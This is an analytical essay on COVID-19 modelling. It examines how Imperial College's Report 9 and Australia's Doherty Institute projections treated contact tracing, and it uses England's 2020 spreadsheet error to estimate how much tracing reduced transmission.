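Ferguson and colleagues examined what a country without a vaccine could achieve by reducing contact between people. They compared two strategies. Mitigation slows the epidemic but leaves R above 1, so the epidemic ends when enough people have become immune. Suppression pushes R below 1 and must keep it there until a vaccine arrives, which they thought could take 18 months or more. They considered only deaths and hospital demand, not the ethical or economic implications.

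Report 9 adapts a simulation built for planning against pandemic influenza, and the adapted code was later released as CovidSim. The program uses census data to create an artificial population and assigns people to households, schools and workplaces. The virus spreads through contacts in those places and in the wider community, where people are more likely to infect others who live nearby. About a third of transmission happens at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third elsewhere. R starts at 2.4, and an average of 6.5 days passes between one infection and the next one it causes.

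Report 9 assumed an IFR of 0.9 percent overall, rising from 0.002 percent in children under 10 to 9.3 percent in people over 80. It also assumed that about 4.4 percent of infected people would need hospital care, that 30 percent of those would need intensive care, and that half of the intensive-care patients would die. Ferguson and colleagues set the size of the epidemic by adjusting the number of early infections until simulated deaths matched the real total on 14 March. This avoided the problem of unrecorded cases but made the result depend on the assumed IFR. Oxford researchers using a rival model soon drew very different conclusions from British deaths.

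### What it projected

Report 9 projected that 81 percent of people in Britain and the United States would catch the virus if nobody did anything about it, a scenario it called unlikely. About 510,000 people would die in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, not counting extra deaths caused by overcrowded hospitals. Demand for intensive care would peak at more than 30 times capacity in both countries.

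The simulation's detail contributed little to these totals. In an ordinary SEIR model with an R of 2.4, about 88 percent of the population is eventually infected. In a country of 65 million, with an IFR of 0.9 percent, that means about 515,000 deaths. The detail was useful for comparing measures that affect homes, schools and workplaces differently.

Report 9 modelled five main measures: isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households, social distancing by people over 70, social distancing by everyone, and closing schools and universities. The best mitigation package combined the first three. It would cut peak demand for intensive care by two-thirds and halve deaths, but about 250,000 people would still die in Britain and 1.1 to 1.2 million in the United States, and peak demand would still be at least eight times hospital capacity. Ferguson and colleagues had reached this conclusion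 only in the previous few days, after experience in Italy and Britain doubled the estimate of the number of intensive-care beds needed. They recommended suppression, which required distancing by everyone, isolation of cases, and either household quarantine or school closures.

Since few countries could sustain these measures for 18 months, Report 9 also simulated restrictions that switch on and off. Distancing and school closures begin when the number of new COVID-19 patients diagnosed in intensive care exceeds a threshold, between 60 and 400 a week across Britain, and stop when it falls to a quarter of that. Isolation and household quarantine continue throughout. With an R of 2.4, all four suppression measures and a threshold of 100, about 13,000 people die over two years and demand for intensive care peaks at 1,800 beds, against a capacity of roughly 5,000. Distancing is in force 77 percent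 of the time. With a threshold of 400, deaths triple to 39,000 and the peak only just stays within capacity, with distancing still in force 71 percent of the time.

Counting intensive-care patients was a sensible response to poor data, because hospitals tested the sickest people most completely. *Timing and Triggering of NPIs*, an earlier Imperial paper for the government's advisers, had found that surveillance by family doctors covered too few people to trigger local measures. It also warned that intensive-care admissions would peak one to two weeks later than the cases doctors saw. Report 9 allows two to three weeks for a new restriction to show up in hospital figures. If infections double every five days, they grow 7- to 18-fold in that time, so the threshold has to be low. With an R of 2.6, 200 patients a week was the latest safe point to act.

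### Isolation without tracing

Report 9 did include part of case-finding. It assumes that two-thirds of infected people have clear enough symptoms to isolate and that 70 percent of those comply, so about 47 percent of infected people stay home for a week, starting the day after their symptoms begin, and cut their contacts outside the household by three-quarters. Under household quarantine, everyone who lives with them stays home for 14 days, though only half of households comply. In the model, isolation alone lowered peak intensive-care demand by 33 percent and deaths by 17 percent. Adding household quarantine raised these reductions to 53 and 31 percent.

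These measures depend on symptoms and require no test. A person who infects a colleague on Monday and develops symptoms on Wednesday stays at home from Thursday, but nobody warns the colleague. Nobody tests the wider population for infected people without symptoms either. Ferguson and colleagues did not simulate testing or contact tracing, but they mention both in their discussion as measures, like those in South Korea, that would become "more feasible" once case numbers fell.

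Report 9's type of model could have included contact tracing because, unlike a compartmental model, a simulation of individuals can record who met whom. The Imperial team later simulated tracing in detail. Other modellers also left tracing out in March. *The effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases, deaths and demand* (2020), a study from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, explored school closures, distancing, shielding of older people, self-isolation and lockdowns. Like Report 9, it concluded that only lockdown-type measures would protect hospitals. That agreement makes the projections for those measures more credible, but it can't show what tracing would have added.

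Leaving out contact tracing matters most for the projections in which distancing switches on and off. Whenever distancing stops in the simulation, only isolation and household quarantine remain. These leave R above 1, so infections always rise again until the next threshold triggers distancing. If tracing had kept R below 1 during those periods, distancing would not have needed to restart.

### The objection from Shen, Taleb and Bar-Yam

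One day after Report 9 appeared, Shen, Taleb and Bar-Yam (2020) objected in *Review of Ferguson et al "Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions"* that it left out contact tracing. They agreed that mitigation would overwhelm hospitals and that suppression was essential. But they thought a few weeks of lockdown would be enough, because by then health workers could find almost everyone still infectious and isolate their contacts before symptoms began. They called Report 9's conclusion that outbreaks would return "wrong" and pointed to China, which had reported one new domestic case the previous day.

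Their main argument is that a shrinking epidemic differs from a growing one. In Report 9, a thousand infections lead to the same growth in either case, apart from the effect of immunity. But a government that has used a lockdown to build laboratories and hire tracers can respond to those infections in ways it couldn't before. Small outbreaks may also die out by themselves.

This is a good argument, but "a few weeks" was optimistic for a country with a large epidemic. With 6.5 days between infections, five weeks of lockdown would cut daily infections to about a seventh of their original number if R fell to 0.7, and to about 1/42 if R fell to 0.5. A country that started with 50,000 infections a day would still have more than 1,000 a day, even with R at 0.5.

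Two of Shen and colleagues' other criticisms were mistaken. They thought the model used SIR differential equations, but it simulated individuals. They also wrote that it ignored superspreading, in which a few people cause many infections, but Report 9 varies infectiousness between people. Under its assumptions, about a fifth of infected people account for four-fifths of the total infectiousness. Their criticism about mass gatherings was stronger. Ferguson and colleagues expected little benefit from stopping these events because people spend much less time at them than at home or at work, but this reasoning may not account for the danger of one very infectious person in a crowd.

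Shen and colleagues had wanted tracing to follow a lockdown. A later letter to The BMJ, *The paper does not acknowledge the limitations of the Imperial model*, took the objection further, arguing that South Korea, Taiwan and New Zealand had succeeded by finding, testing, tracing and isolating people "without lockdown". New Zealand is a poor example, since it imposed one of the strictest lockdowns anywhere.

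### Could Britain have traced enough contacts?

One reply to these critics is that Britain couldn't have done it. *Efficacy of contact tracing for the containment of the 2019 novel coronavirus* (Keeling, Hollingsworth and Read, 2020) provides the best numbers for testing this. It uses a survey in which 5,802 people in Britain described more than 50,000 social encounters to simulate which contacts an infected person would infect and which ones tracers could identify. The study appeared in a journal in October 2020 but deals with the early outbreak, when Britain was still tracing the contacts of imported cases.

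On average, an infected person had 217 contacts over two weeks. Of these, 59 lasted at least 15 minutes, and the infected person could identify 36 of them. Those 36 included 93 percent of the people who would become infected, because the virus spreads most easily through long and repeated contact. If tracers reached all of them before they became infectious, R would fall from 3 to 0.18. If tracers reached only a random fraction f of them, the reduction would shrink in proportion:

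R = 3 − 2.82f

R falls below 1 when f exceeds 71 percent.

Keeling and colleagues call their assumptions extremely optimistic. Every infected person, including those without symptoms, has to become a known case, and tracers have to be fast. The 70-year-old woman in the earlier example took a test on day 8. Given the study's four-day latent period, someone she infected on day 5 would become infectious around day 9, so even with an instant result, tracers would have one day to find that person. Transmission before symptoms therefore makes tracing harder but also more valuable, because isolating people after their symptoms begin misses these early infections.

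The workload was an even bigger problem in mid-March. With an IFR of 0.9 percent and three weeks from infection to death, one death a day means about 111 infections a day three weeks earlier. If infections double every five days, there are now about 2,000 a day. Tracing 36 contacts for each means reaching more than 70,000 new people a day, and Britain was already recording several deaths a day. The country had also largely stopped testing people outside hospitals, so it couldn't have identified most of the cases whose contacts needed tracing.

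By mid-March 2020, South Korea had brought a large outbreak under control with extensive testing, tracing and isolation, and without a national stay-at-home order. This is strong evidence that a country can suppress the virus with fewer restrictions than Report 9 considered necessary. It is weaker evidence about the effect of tracing alone, because South Korea also kept schools closed and discouraged gatherings, and many of the people infected early belonged to one religious group, which made them easier to find. It also does not show that Britain could have done the same on 16 March, when it had few tests and the virus had already spread undetected.

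Contact tracing that is too weak to stop an epidemic can still slow it. A letter in Inference makes this point against writers who considered tracing futile once infection is widespread. A spreadsheet error that delayed tracing in England in autumn 2020 made it possible to measure the effect.

### What happened when Imperial added tracing

*Strategies for long-term management of COVID-19 transmission*, a later paper by the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team, tests the omission more directly. It simulated what would happen if Britain relaxed its lockdown at the end of May 2020, which is close to the situation Shen and colleagues had in mind. It used a higher initial R than Report 9, at 3, and assumed better compliance, with 90 percent of people with symptoms isolating and 75 percent of households observing quarantine.

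The table shows projected deaths from June to December with schools closed and both of those measures in place. In the last column, a third of all transmission happens before symptoms.

| Additional measures | Deaths, standard assumptions | Deaths, more spread before symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 364,000 | 345,000 |
| Tracing at 90 percent coverage, with a half-day delay | 129,000 | 110,000 |
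| The same, plus tracing contacts of contacts | 63,000 | 57,000 |
| The same, plus isolation outside the home | 4,300 | 6,000 |
| Reduced social distancing, no tracing | 22,000 | 57,000 |
| Reduced social distancing, plus tracing of contacts and their contacts | 1,300 | 3,000 |

Fast tracing of direct contacts prevented almost two-thirds of the deaths but left a very large epidemic. Reduced distancing without tracing, with social contacts at half their normal level and work contacts at three-quarters, did much better. Only the most demanding programme, which isolated people outside their homes and traced contacts of contacts, came close to replacing distancing. South Korea isolated many people this way, but the team thought tracing contacts of contacts would require giving phones to people who didn't have them.

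With reduced distancing and schools open except for two-week closures whenever a case appeared, the simulation projected 18,703 deaths without tracing. A more realistic tracing programme, with 80 percent coverage and a one-day delay, still lowered this to 7,706. When more transmission happened before symptoms, the same programme lowered projected deaths from 75,262 to 20,387. The team concluded that substantial distancing would have to continue, that tracing had to take less than two days, and that even a successful programme might have to reach 70,000 to 200,000 contacts a day at its peak.

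Report 9 also underestimated how much people spread the virus before symptoms, which made isolation look more effective than it was. It assumed that people who develop symptoms become infectious only 12 hours beforehand, whereas CDC later estimated that half of their transmission happens before symptoms. In the later simulation, increasing spread before symptoms quadrupled deaths under the policy without tracing, a larger change than adding tracing produced. Correcting Report 9 only for the missing tracing could therefore have made its projections too optimistic.

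### Influence on policy and the later inquiry

SAGE, the British government's scientific advisory group, considered *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* on 16 March 2020, the day it was published. It was one of four papers behind the consensus view of the government's modelling committee. A *Washington Post* article the next day, quoted in a University of Iowa assignment, called it a "chilling scientific paper" and credited it with changing policy in Britain and the United States. The report mattered, but its effect is hard to isolate because the team had been sharing results with the government for weeks. Britain announced advisory restrictions on the day of publication and a mandatory lockdown a week later.

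Critics later attacked the quality of the code. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides files that reproduce the report's main tables, and independent checkers certified them. This answers the charge that nobody could repeat the calculations, but it doesn't show which scenarios the team should have run.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has since supported parts of both sides' case. In *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), it concluded that lockdowns undoubtedly saved lives but became inevitable only because of what governments had done and failed to do. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, a mandatory lockdown was already unavoidable by the time ministers first considered one. The inquiry also cited modelling in which a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England during the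 first wave. That number is a projection, but it suggests that waiting for a tracing system would have led to many more deaths.

Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry* reports that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report*, published on 19 November 2026, found that Britain had a reliable test in January 2020 but lacked the coordinated laboratory capacity to keep testing widely. Community testing therefore stopped by March. The inquiry also found that people asked to isolate received too little financial and practical support. The shortage of tests in March was real, but it resulted partly from earlier decisions, and a government could reduce it within months. Ferguson and colleagues therefore had good reason to leave tracing out of a projection for April, but much less reason to leave it out of every scenario in a two-year simulation.

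### How much the omission changes the answer

Keeling and colleagues' result allows a rough estimate of the bias. In their model, full tracing prevents 94 percent of transmission. If f is the share of traceable contacts reached before they become infectious, counting contacts of undetected cases as missed, then tracing reduces Report 9's initial R of 2.4 to 2.4 × (1 − 0.94f). Restrictions then have to bring R from that level down to 1.

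Without tracing, restrictions must cut transmission by 58 percent. If tracers reach 10 percent of contacts in time, the necessary cut is 54 percent, which would hardly change a government's decision. If they reach 40 percent, it falls to 33 percent, and at 62 percent tracing is enough by itself. Tracing would actually lower the necessary cut by less than these figures suggest, because household quarantine already reaches some of the same people.

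Britain was near the bottom of that range in mid-March, so leaving out tracing only slightly exaggerated the need for the first lockdown. The bias grows with f. An f of 40 percent would require, for example, finding half of all infected people and reaching 80 percent of their contacts in time. A country that managed this after its first wave could keep infections from rising with much milder restrictions than Report 9 projected for the following two years.

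## Australia's 2021 reopening plan: projections that depended on contact tracing

Britain had too few tests in March 2020 for contact tracing to change a projection much. By the middle of 2021, Australia had closed its borders and ended most of its outbreaks, and its health departments had more than a year of records on how quickly they found and isolated infected people. The modellers who advised on reopening used those records to include case-finding in their projections, but they still had to decide how well it would work in an epidemic larger than any Australia had yet seen.

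### Three linked models

In July 2021 Australia's National Cabinet, in which the prime minister meets the state and territory leaders, set out a plan to stop aiming for zero cases. Governments would keep suppressing outbreaks with early lockdowns until 70 percent of people aged 16 and over had received two vaccine doses. They would then let the virus circulate under light restrictions, and relax these further at 80 percent. Because the percentages excluded children under 16, the 70 percent threshold meant vaccinating about 56 percent of the whole population. The Doherty Institute, an infectious-disease research centre in Melbourne, led the modelling behind both thresholds.

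The Doherty Institute's *Doherty Modelling Report* (2021) describes three models that run in sequence. A roll-out model calculates how many people in each age group have had each vaccine by a given date, based on planned deliveries, the location of vaccination sites and people's willingness to drive to them. These numbers go into a transmission model of about 24 million simulated individuals, who meet at random but at rates that depend on their ages. Infected people follow the usual SEIR stages, spending 2.5 days exposed and 5 days infectious. The simulated epidemic starts with 30 infected, unvaccinated people once vaccination reaches the chosen threshold, and runs for 180 days while vaccination continues.

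A clinical model then uses age and vaccination status to calculate how many of the people with symptomatic infections each day go to hospital, need intensive care or die. Only hospital patients die in this model, and their risk of death doesn't rise when hospitals are full. Deaths don't affect the course of the epidemic, and restrictions stay at the same level for all 180 days, even if the outbreak worsens.

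### Case-finding as a time to isolation

The transmission model draws an isolation time for each simulated person who catches the virus, rather than following chains of contacts. Once isolated, the person infects nobody. These isolation times take the place of the detection rate δ in the simple formula.

In *COVID-19 vaccine coverage targets to inform reopening plans* (Conway, Walker and colleagues, 2022), the modellers describe how they estimated the time infected people took to isolate. They used New South Wales records from July 2020 to January 2021, when the state had few cases and its tracers kept up with them. They calculated that these isolation times reduced transmission by 54 percent compared with no case-finding, and called this level "optimal". For other times and places, they assumed that the time to isolation rose or fell in proportion to the time between symptoms and testing.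 For Victoria on 4 August 2020, the peak of Melbourne's second wave, this gave a reduction of 43 percent, which they called "partial".

The Doherty Institute's *Modelling definitions and Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) describes both percentages as observed reductions, but the modellers calculated them from isolation times, and nobody compared transmission with and without case-finding. The percentages therefore depend on what the modellers assumed about when infected people are most infectious and how strictly they isolate. England's spreadsheet error in autumn 2020 would provide more direct evidence of how case-finding affects transmission.

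Both estimates also predate Delta, which was the relevant variant by mid-2021. The Doherty Institute replied that isolation removes a proportion of a person's infectiousness, and that the same proportion can be applied to any strain. This is reasonable if people spread Delta on the same timetable as earlier strains, but if they spread it sooner, isolating them after the same delay prevents a smaller proportion of transmission.

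### The reproduction number with and without case-finding

The modellers started from an R of 3.6 for Delta in an unvaccinated population, with partial case-finding and the light restrictions that New South Wales had in March 2021. They call this the transmission potential because it describes spread in the general population and not only among current cases. Partial case-finding reduces transmission by 43%, so without it the transmission potential would be 6.32, since 6.32 × (1 − 0.43) = 3.6.

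They assumed that separate measures multiply:

R = 6.32 × c × v × p

Here c is the share of transmission that remains after case-finding, which is 0.57 when case-finding is partial and 0.46 when it is optimal. The share that remains after vaccination is v, and the share that remains after any restrictions beyond the March 2021 baseline is p, so p equals 1 at baseline.

With 70 percent coverage, partial case-finding and baseline restrictions, the published R is about 1.4. Dividing by 0.57 gives an R of about 2.5 with no case-finding, and multiplying that by 0.46 gives about 1.1 with optimal case-finding. The table repeats the calculation for the other coverage levels. The values for partial case-finding come from the Doherty Institute and assume the vaccination strategy it called "transmission reducing", which opened vaccination to younger adults from the end of August. The other two columns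 are back-calculated from its figures and are correct only if the effects of the measures multiply.

| Coverage, ages 16 and over | R with no case-finding | R with partial case-finding | R with optimal case-finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 60 percent | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 70 percent | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 80 percent | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

By this calculation, a country with 80 percent coverage and no case-finding would have a higher R than one with 50 percent coverage and partial case-finding. Infections would also grow at very different speeds. In an ordinary SEIR model with the same average durations, they double about every four and a half days at an R of 2.5, every two weeks at 1.4 and every six weeks at 1.1.

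The need for lockdowns changes in the same way. If R is above 1 under mild restrictions (R₁) and below 1 under strict ones (R₂), a government can hold cases steady in the long run by switching between them. The Doherty Institute calculated the share of time it would have to spend under the strict ones as:

share = −log(R₁) / (log(R₂) − log(R₁))

At 70 percent vaccination coverage, the strictest lockdown would have been needed 41 percent of the time with partial case-finding and 15 percent with optimal case-finding, with baseline restrictions the rest of the time. These shares imply that the strictest lockdown reduced transmission by about 56 percent, which would lower an R of 2.5 to about 1.1. Because that is still above 1, even keeping the strictest lockdown in place permanently would not quite have stopped the epidemic in the model without case-finding.

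That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because "no case-finding" is an extreme assumption. Many people with a fever would stay at home even if nobody tested them or called their contacts. Tracing also overlaps with lockdowns and household quarantine, so removing it during a lockdown should increase transmission by less than the multiplication implies. Vaccination could cause an error in the other direction. If vaccinated people have mild symptoms and don't get tested, case-finding will prevent less than 43 percent of transmission, and R will be higher than the published 1.4.

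### 1,908 deaths or 16

*Doherty Institute modelling*, a wire-service summary in the Canberra Times, gave projections for an outbreak beginning at 70 percent vaccination coverage. With partial case-finding, 390,362 people would have symptomatic infections over 180 days and 1,908 would die. With optimal case-finding, there would be 2,762 symptomatic infections and 16 deaths.

The projected difference of nearly 1,900 deaths cannot be attributed to better tracing alone, because the two scenarios also had different restrictions. The newspaper summary listed both results under "ongoing low-level restrictions", but the executive summary of the technical report's addendum, which contains these projections, compares baseline restrictions and partial case-finding with low restrictions and optimal case-finding. "Low" is the next level up from baseline and includes tighter limits on the number of people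 in venues. The addendum later repeats that the optimal results include low restrictions, and the list of frequently asked questions confirms that the higher death figure assumes baseline restrictions throughout.

The addendum introduces its results with a sentence that contradicts this, according to which all scenarios assume baseline restrictions and partial case-finding. That can't be true of tables labelled "optimal". The same sentence is correct in the main report, so it was probably carried over by mistake. Based on the report's description, the lower figure comes from better case-finding and tighter restrictions together.

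The size of the lower figure doesn't fit that description very well. The report's lockdown calculations imply that low restrictions cut transmission by about a quarter, which would bring R down to about 0.85 with optimal case-finding. At that R, 30 infections should lead to about 200 in total before the outbreak dies out, but the simulation produced more than 2,700 with symptoms. An R of 1.1, the value for optimal case-finding with baseline restrictions, fits better. Either the virus spread more easily in the simulation than in the simpler calculation, or those runs left out the low restrictions. Conway and colleagues later reported that optimal case-finding under baseline restrictions suppressed the epidemic about as well as partial case-finding under low restrictions, so either optimal case-finding or low restrictions alone would have prevented most of the deaths. They added that nobody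 thought Australia could keep up optimal case-finding for long.

In August the Doherty Institute corrected the higher projection to 385,983 symptomatic infections and 1,457 deaths, and the lower one to 2,737 and 13. According to its erratum, the code for the summary tables had added the results for people over 60 to those for people over 70, which counted everyone over 70 twice. The error did not affect the simulations. In the corrected results, people over 70 account for about 1 percent of symptomatic infections but 31 percent of deaths, so the mistake had barely changed the number of infections but had inflated deaths by almost a third. A model that didn't separate deaths by age could not have contained this error, but it would have been much less useful for planning a vaccination programme.

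A small change in R makes a large difference to these totals because it compounds over six months. If Australia vaccinated its oldest people first, R at 70 percent coverage would be 1.5 instead of 1.4. The model projected 2,710 deaths in that case instead of 1,457, even though more of the people at highest risk would have been vaccinated when the outbreak began. The difference in R between partial and optimal case-finding is nearly three times as large as this one.

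### The critics and the limits of tracing

Given this sensitivity, critics asked whether Australia's tracers could do what the modellers assumed. Stobart and Duckett argued in *The Doherty modelling suggests the Government's COVID reopening plan is reckless*, written for the Grattan Institute, a think tank, that without nearly perfect case-finding the plan would lead to either many deaths or more lockdowns. They pointed out that Victoria had recently imposed a hard lockdown when it had few cases, which suggested that the state didn't trust its tracers to contain Delta. They criticised the governments that wrote the plan more than the modellers.

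*Doherty modelling* (Saunders and Denniss, 2021), a paper from another think tank, the Australia Institute, criticised the model's structure. The modellers set the effect of case-finding before each simulation began, and it stayed the same whether there were 30 cases or 30,000. In reality, more cases slow down tracing, and slower tracing increases transmission, which leads to more cases. Saunders and Denniss asked the modellers to add this feedback loop and rerun the model before governments acted on the results.

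The concern about case numbers was justified. The model's partial level of contact tracing came from a day when Victoria was recording about 700 cases. In the scenario with 1,457 deaths, Australia averages more than 2,100 symptomatic infections a day for six months, and many more at the peak. The Australia Institute's *What the Doherty Modelling really tells us about opening up* noted that New South Wales had already passed 1,000 cases a day, and that more than 800 of a day's cases had no known link to another case when the state last published that figure. The modellers had no Australian data on case-finding under that much strain, and they assumed that it would never get worse than it had been in Melbourne.

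Contreras and colleagues (2021), in *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate*, modelled an epidemic in which contact tracers could handle only a limited number of cases. Their compartmental model used values based on Germany. Below the limit, testing and tracing could control the epidemic if people also maintained some distancing. The researchers call this control metastable because a temporary rise in infections could exceed the tracers' capacity and tip the epidemic into uncontrolled growth.

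A simplified calculation with the Australian figures shows why. Suppose coverage is 70 percent, low restrictions are in force, and tracers can handle 500 cases a day to the optimal standard but can do nothing about any others. R is about 0.85 for the cases they handle and 1.85 for the rest. If there are n cases a day, and n is more than 500, the average is

R = 1.85 − 500/n

The outbreak shrinks below about 590 cases a day and grows above that threshold. R is 0.94 at 550 cases a day, 1.08 at 650, 1.35 at 1,000 and 1.6 at 2,000, so growth speeds up as the tracers fall further behind. A single large cluster could push a city over the threshold, and the city would then need tighter restrictions to get back below it, even though its vaccination coverage and tracing workforce hadn't changed.

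Real capacity limits are less abrupt, because an overworked tracing team still reaches some people and laboratories still return some results on time, but other models show the same general pattern. *A mathematical model to assess the effectiveness of test-trace-isolate-and-quarantine under limited capacities* describes a simulation that starts with about 300 confirmed cases a day, with case-finding becoming less effective as infections spread. *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing* reports that when tests are scarce, a small change in conditions can make the peak of an epidemic jump instead of rising gradually. A government that based its reopening plan on a slightly optimistic assumption could therefore face a much higher peak than it projected.

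Contreras and colleagues also found that realistic testing and tracing can control an epidemic whose R would otherwise be about 1.5 to 2.5. At 70 percent vaccination coverage, the Australian model's R without case-finding was at the top of that range, so tracing could not get much worse before it failed to control the epidemic.

A fixed effect can also be too pessimistic. The scenario with 1,457 deaths assumes that case-finding works only at the partial level from the first day, when the whole country has 30 infections. Tracers in New South Wales had done better than that with small outbreaks. If they did so again, infections would at first double every six weeks instead of every two, and vaccination coverage in the modelled roll-out rose from 70 to 80 percent in only two weeks. A model in which the effect of case-finding varied with the number of cases might therefore have projected fewer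 deaths from an outbreak that began with 30 infections. It would probably have projected more deaths from one that began with thousands, which was the more likely situation in New South Wales by late August.

Hyde, Grafton and Kompas (2021) estimated that 29,000 Australians would eventually die if the country dropped all public health measures with 70 percent of people over 16 vaccinated, even if 95 percent of those over 60 were. That is 20 times the Doherty Institute's projection of 1,457 deaths. The two aren't directly comparable, because Hyde and colleagues assumed that everyone would eventually be exposed to the virus, whereas the Doherty Institute counted deaths over only 180 days and kept baseline restrictions and case-finding in place.

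Nearly all of the gap in projected deaths comes from the number of infections. Hyde and colleagues projected 6.9 million symptomatic cases, so about 0.42 percent of people with symptoms die in their projection, compared with 0.38 percent in the Doherty Institute's. They give several reasons why the institute's figures were lower, including case-finding that keeps working at very high case numbers. Their projection is a useful reminder of how much the institute's figure of 1,457 deaths leaves out, but because the two projections differ in several ways, it doesn't show how many people would die if tracing alone failed.

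### The modellers' reply

The modellers warned in their first report that case-finding would become less effective as cases rose, so they used the partial level for the main simulations. In an explainer published in August, the Doherty Institute (2021) stressed that its scenarios were deliberately artificial. No government would let an epidemic grow for six months without tightening restrictions. The simulations were meant to compare levels of vaccination under the same conditions, and for that purpose a fixed effect has the advantage of being transparent.

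In September the Doherty Institute (2021) published further simulations in response to the outbreaks in New South Wales and Victoria, starting with tens, hundreds or thousands of infections a day when vaccination reached the threshold. Most of the conclusions held, except that the outbreak came earlier and grew larger if a state reopened at 70 percent coverage with thousands of daily infections, partial case-finding and only baseline restrictions. If it reopened at 80 percent, the initial number of infections made much less difference to the total. The institute advised governments to keep suppressing cases until coverage reached 80 percent, and in a later article (Doherty Institute, 2021) it recommended "medium" restrictions until then for places with many cases. These included stay-at-home orders with exceptions for work and study.

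The new simulations answered part of the criticism by showing that a high starting number of cases was dangerous at 70 percent coverage, and the advice changed accordingly. But they still held case-finding at the partial level, which assumed that tracers facing thousands of cases a day would perform as well as Victoria's had with hundreds. Saunders and Denniss had asked what would happen if the tracers did worse. Simulating a 30 percent reduction in transmission instead of 43 percent would have been an easy way to find out. By the same multiplication as before, this would have raised R at 70 percent coverage from 1.4 to about 1.7, nearly the level the institute had projected for 60 percent coverage, which it considered too low for reopening.

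### After reopening

Delta was already established in New South Wales, Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory before they reached 70 percent vaccination coverage. According to Conway and colleagues, state and territory governments responded with strict stay-at-home orders, then eased to roughly medium restrictions at 70 percent coverage and low restrictions at 80 percent. By November 2021 the first Delta waves had peaked and were falling, and hospitals could manage the remaining cases. The modellers consider this consistent with their scenarios.

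Victoria's reopening is also some evidence against the critics' worst fears. The state had thousands of cases a day when it reached 70 percent vaccination coverage, well beyond the level at which its tracers had struggled in 2020, but the epidemic did not grow out of control. This doesn't show that case-finding was still preventing 43 percent of transmission. Vaccination coverage had passed 80 percent and was still rising, and restrictions were tighter than in the scenario with 1,457 deaths, which could have made up for much less effective tracing. No state held baseline restrictions for 180 days, so the death projection itself was not tested. If one had, deaths would probably have exceeded the projection, because Delta proved more severe than the modellers had assumed.

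In November the consortium still considered case-finding critical, but it had begun to recommend a lighter version. The Doherty Institute (2021) expected about half of all infections to be in vaccinated people once coverage passed 70 percent. Since those infections would be milder and less contagious, health departments could simplify how they managed vaccinated cases and their contacts.

Omicron reached Australia later that month and soon replaced Delta. It spread more easily, evaded immunity better and caused less severe illness, so the modellers had to revise their assumptions about transmission, vaccines and deaths. When Omicron arrived, five of the eight states and territories still had no cases or only a handful a day. Their first large epidemics came after they had passed the 70 percent threshold, but the projections behind that threshold had not included Omicron.

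## England's spreadsheet error, autumn 2020: what happened when tracing was delayed

Australia's modellers had no direct measurement of how much case-finding reduces transmission. A spreadsheet error in England in autumn 2020 made it possible to measure the effect of contact tracing almost directly. For about a week, the error kept thousands of cases from reaching contact tracers, while tracing continued as usual for other cases.

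### The missing rows

Laboratories in England sent positive results daily to Public Health England, the national health agency, which published the case counts and passed the details to NHS Test and Trace, the tracing service. The agency was using an old Excel file format, XLS, that holds at most 65,536 rows. Once a file was full, any further cases were lost. Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, 15,841 cases, up to a fifth of the total, went missing from the published figures and the tracers' lists. The agency discovered the problem on the night of 2 October.

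People who had tested positive still received their results on time and knew to isolate, but their contacts, about 48,000 people, were not warned promptly. The error therefore provides evidence only about the tracing part of case-finding, because testing and the isolation of known cases continued.

### Publication dates and test dates

In the week before the discovery, the agency published an average of 4,853 cases a day for England. As it added the backlog, it published 10,436 on 3 October and 21,140 on 4 October. The average over the following week was 11,814 a day. A model fitted to these figures would show cases staying near 4,850 a day for a week and then doubling twice in two days.

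Deleting the two odd days doesn't solve the problem, because the weekly average still rises 2.4-fold in nine days, which implies a doubling time of seven days. Spreading the missing cases evenly over the eight days on which they should have appeared raises the earlier average to about 6,800 and lengthens the doubling time to about 11 days.

Counting cases by specimen date, the day the person took the test, avoids the spike. But figures collected in *Does Contact Tracing Work?* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2020) show that these counts also depend on when the modeller downloads them.

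| Date of test | Cases known on 2 October | Known on 4 October | Known on 11 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September | 4,308 | 4,569 | 4,578 |
| 24 September | 5,297 | 6,132 | 6,199 |
| 27 September | 3,635 | 5,898 | 5,944 |
| 30 September | 3,123 | 10,040 | 10,400 |

In the data available on 2 October, the epidemic seemed to have peaked on 24 September. An ordinary correction for late reports would not have helped much. Laboratories normally reported about 96 percent of positive tests within five days, so the corrected count for 27 September would have been about 3,800 cases, 36 percent too low. It would have shown a 13 percent fall from the previous Sunday, although cases had risen by 30 percent. By 4 October the counts by specimen date were nearly right, though the spike in the counts by publication date is permanent. A model fitted to the specimen-date counts would have put the doubling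 time at a little over nine days.

### A comparison of 315 districts

The error affected some parts of England much more than others. The economists Fetzer and Graeber used this variation to estimate the effects of delayed tracing. The agency had not said where the missing cases were, so the economists worked it out from old versions of the official data. For each of 315 local authority districts, they took the final number of positive tests from 20 to 27 September and subtracted the number known on 2 October. This identified 7,242 late referrals. They left out tests from the following days because the error was harder to separate from normal delays.

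Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much cases rose in the districts with many late referrals and in those with few. In simplified form, the equation is:

cases = district effect + date effect + η × (late referrals × after) + controls

Cases and late referrals are both measured per head, and "after" is 0 before the error and 1 from then on. The district effect accounts for lasting differences between places, and the date effect accounts for the national rise. The controls allow districts with different case rates in mid-September to follow different paths. After these adjustments, η is the number of extra cases per day associated with each late referral.

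Fetzer and Graeber estimated η at about 0.6, which implies 25 extra cases over six weeks for each late referral. For 7,242 late referrals, that is about 184,000 cases. Their various methods gave totals of 126,836 to 185,188 extra cases and 1,521 to 2,049 extra deaths. The lower figures are 22.5 percent of all cases and 30.6 percent of all deaths in the study period, although a later table in the same paper puts almost the same number of deaths at 21 percent. The statistical uncertainty is wider than these ranges, with 90 percent intervals for deaths running from 295 to 3,689.

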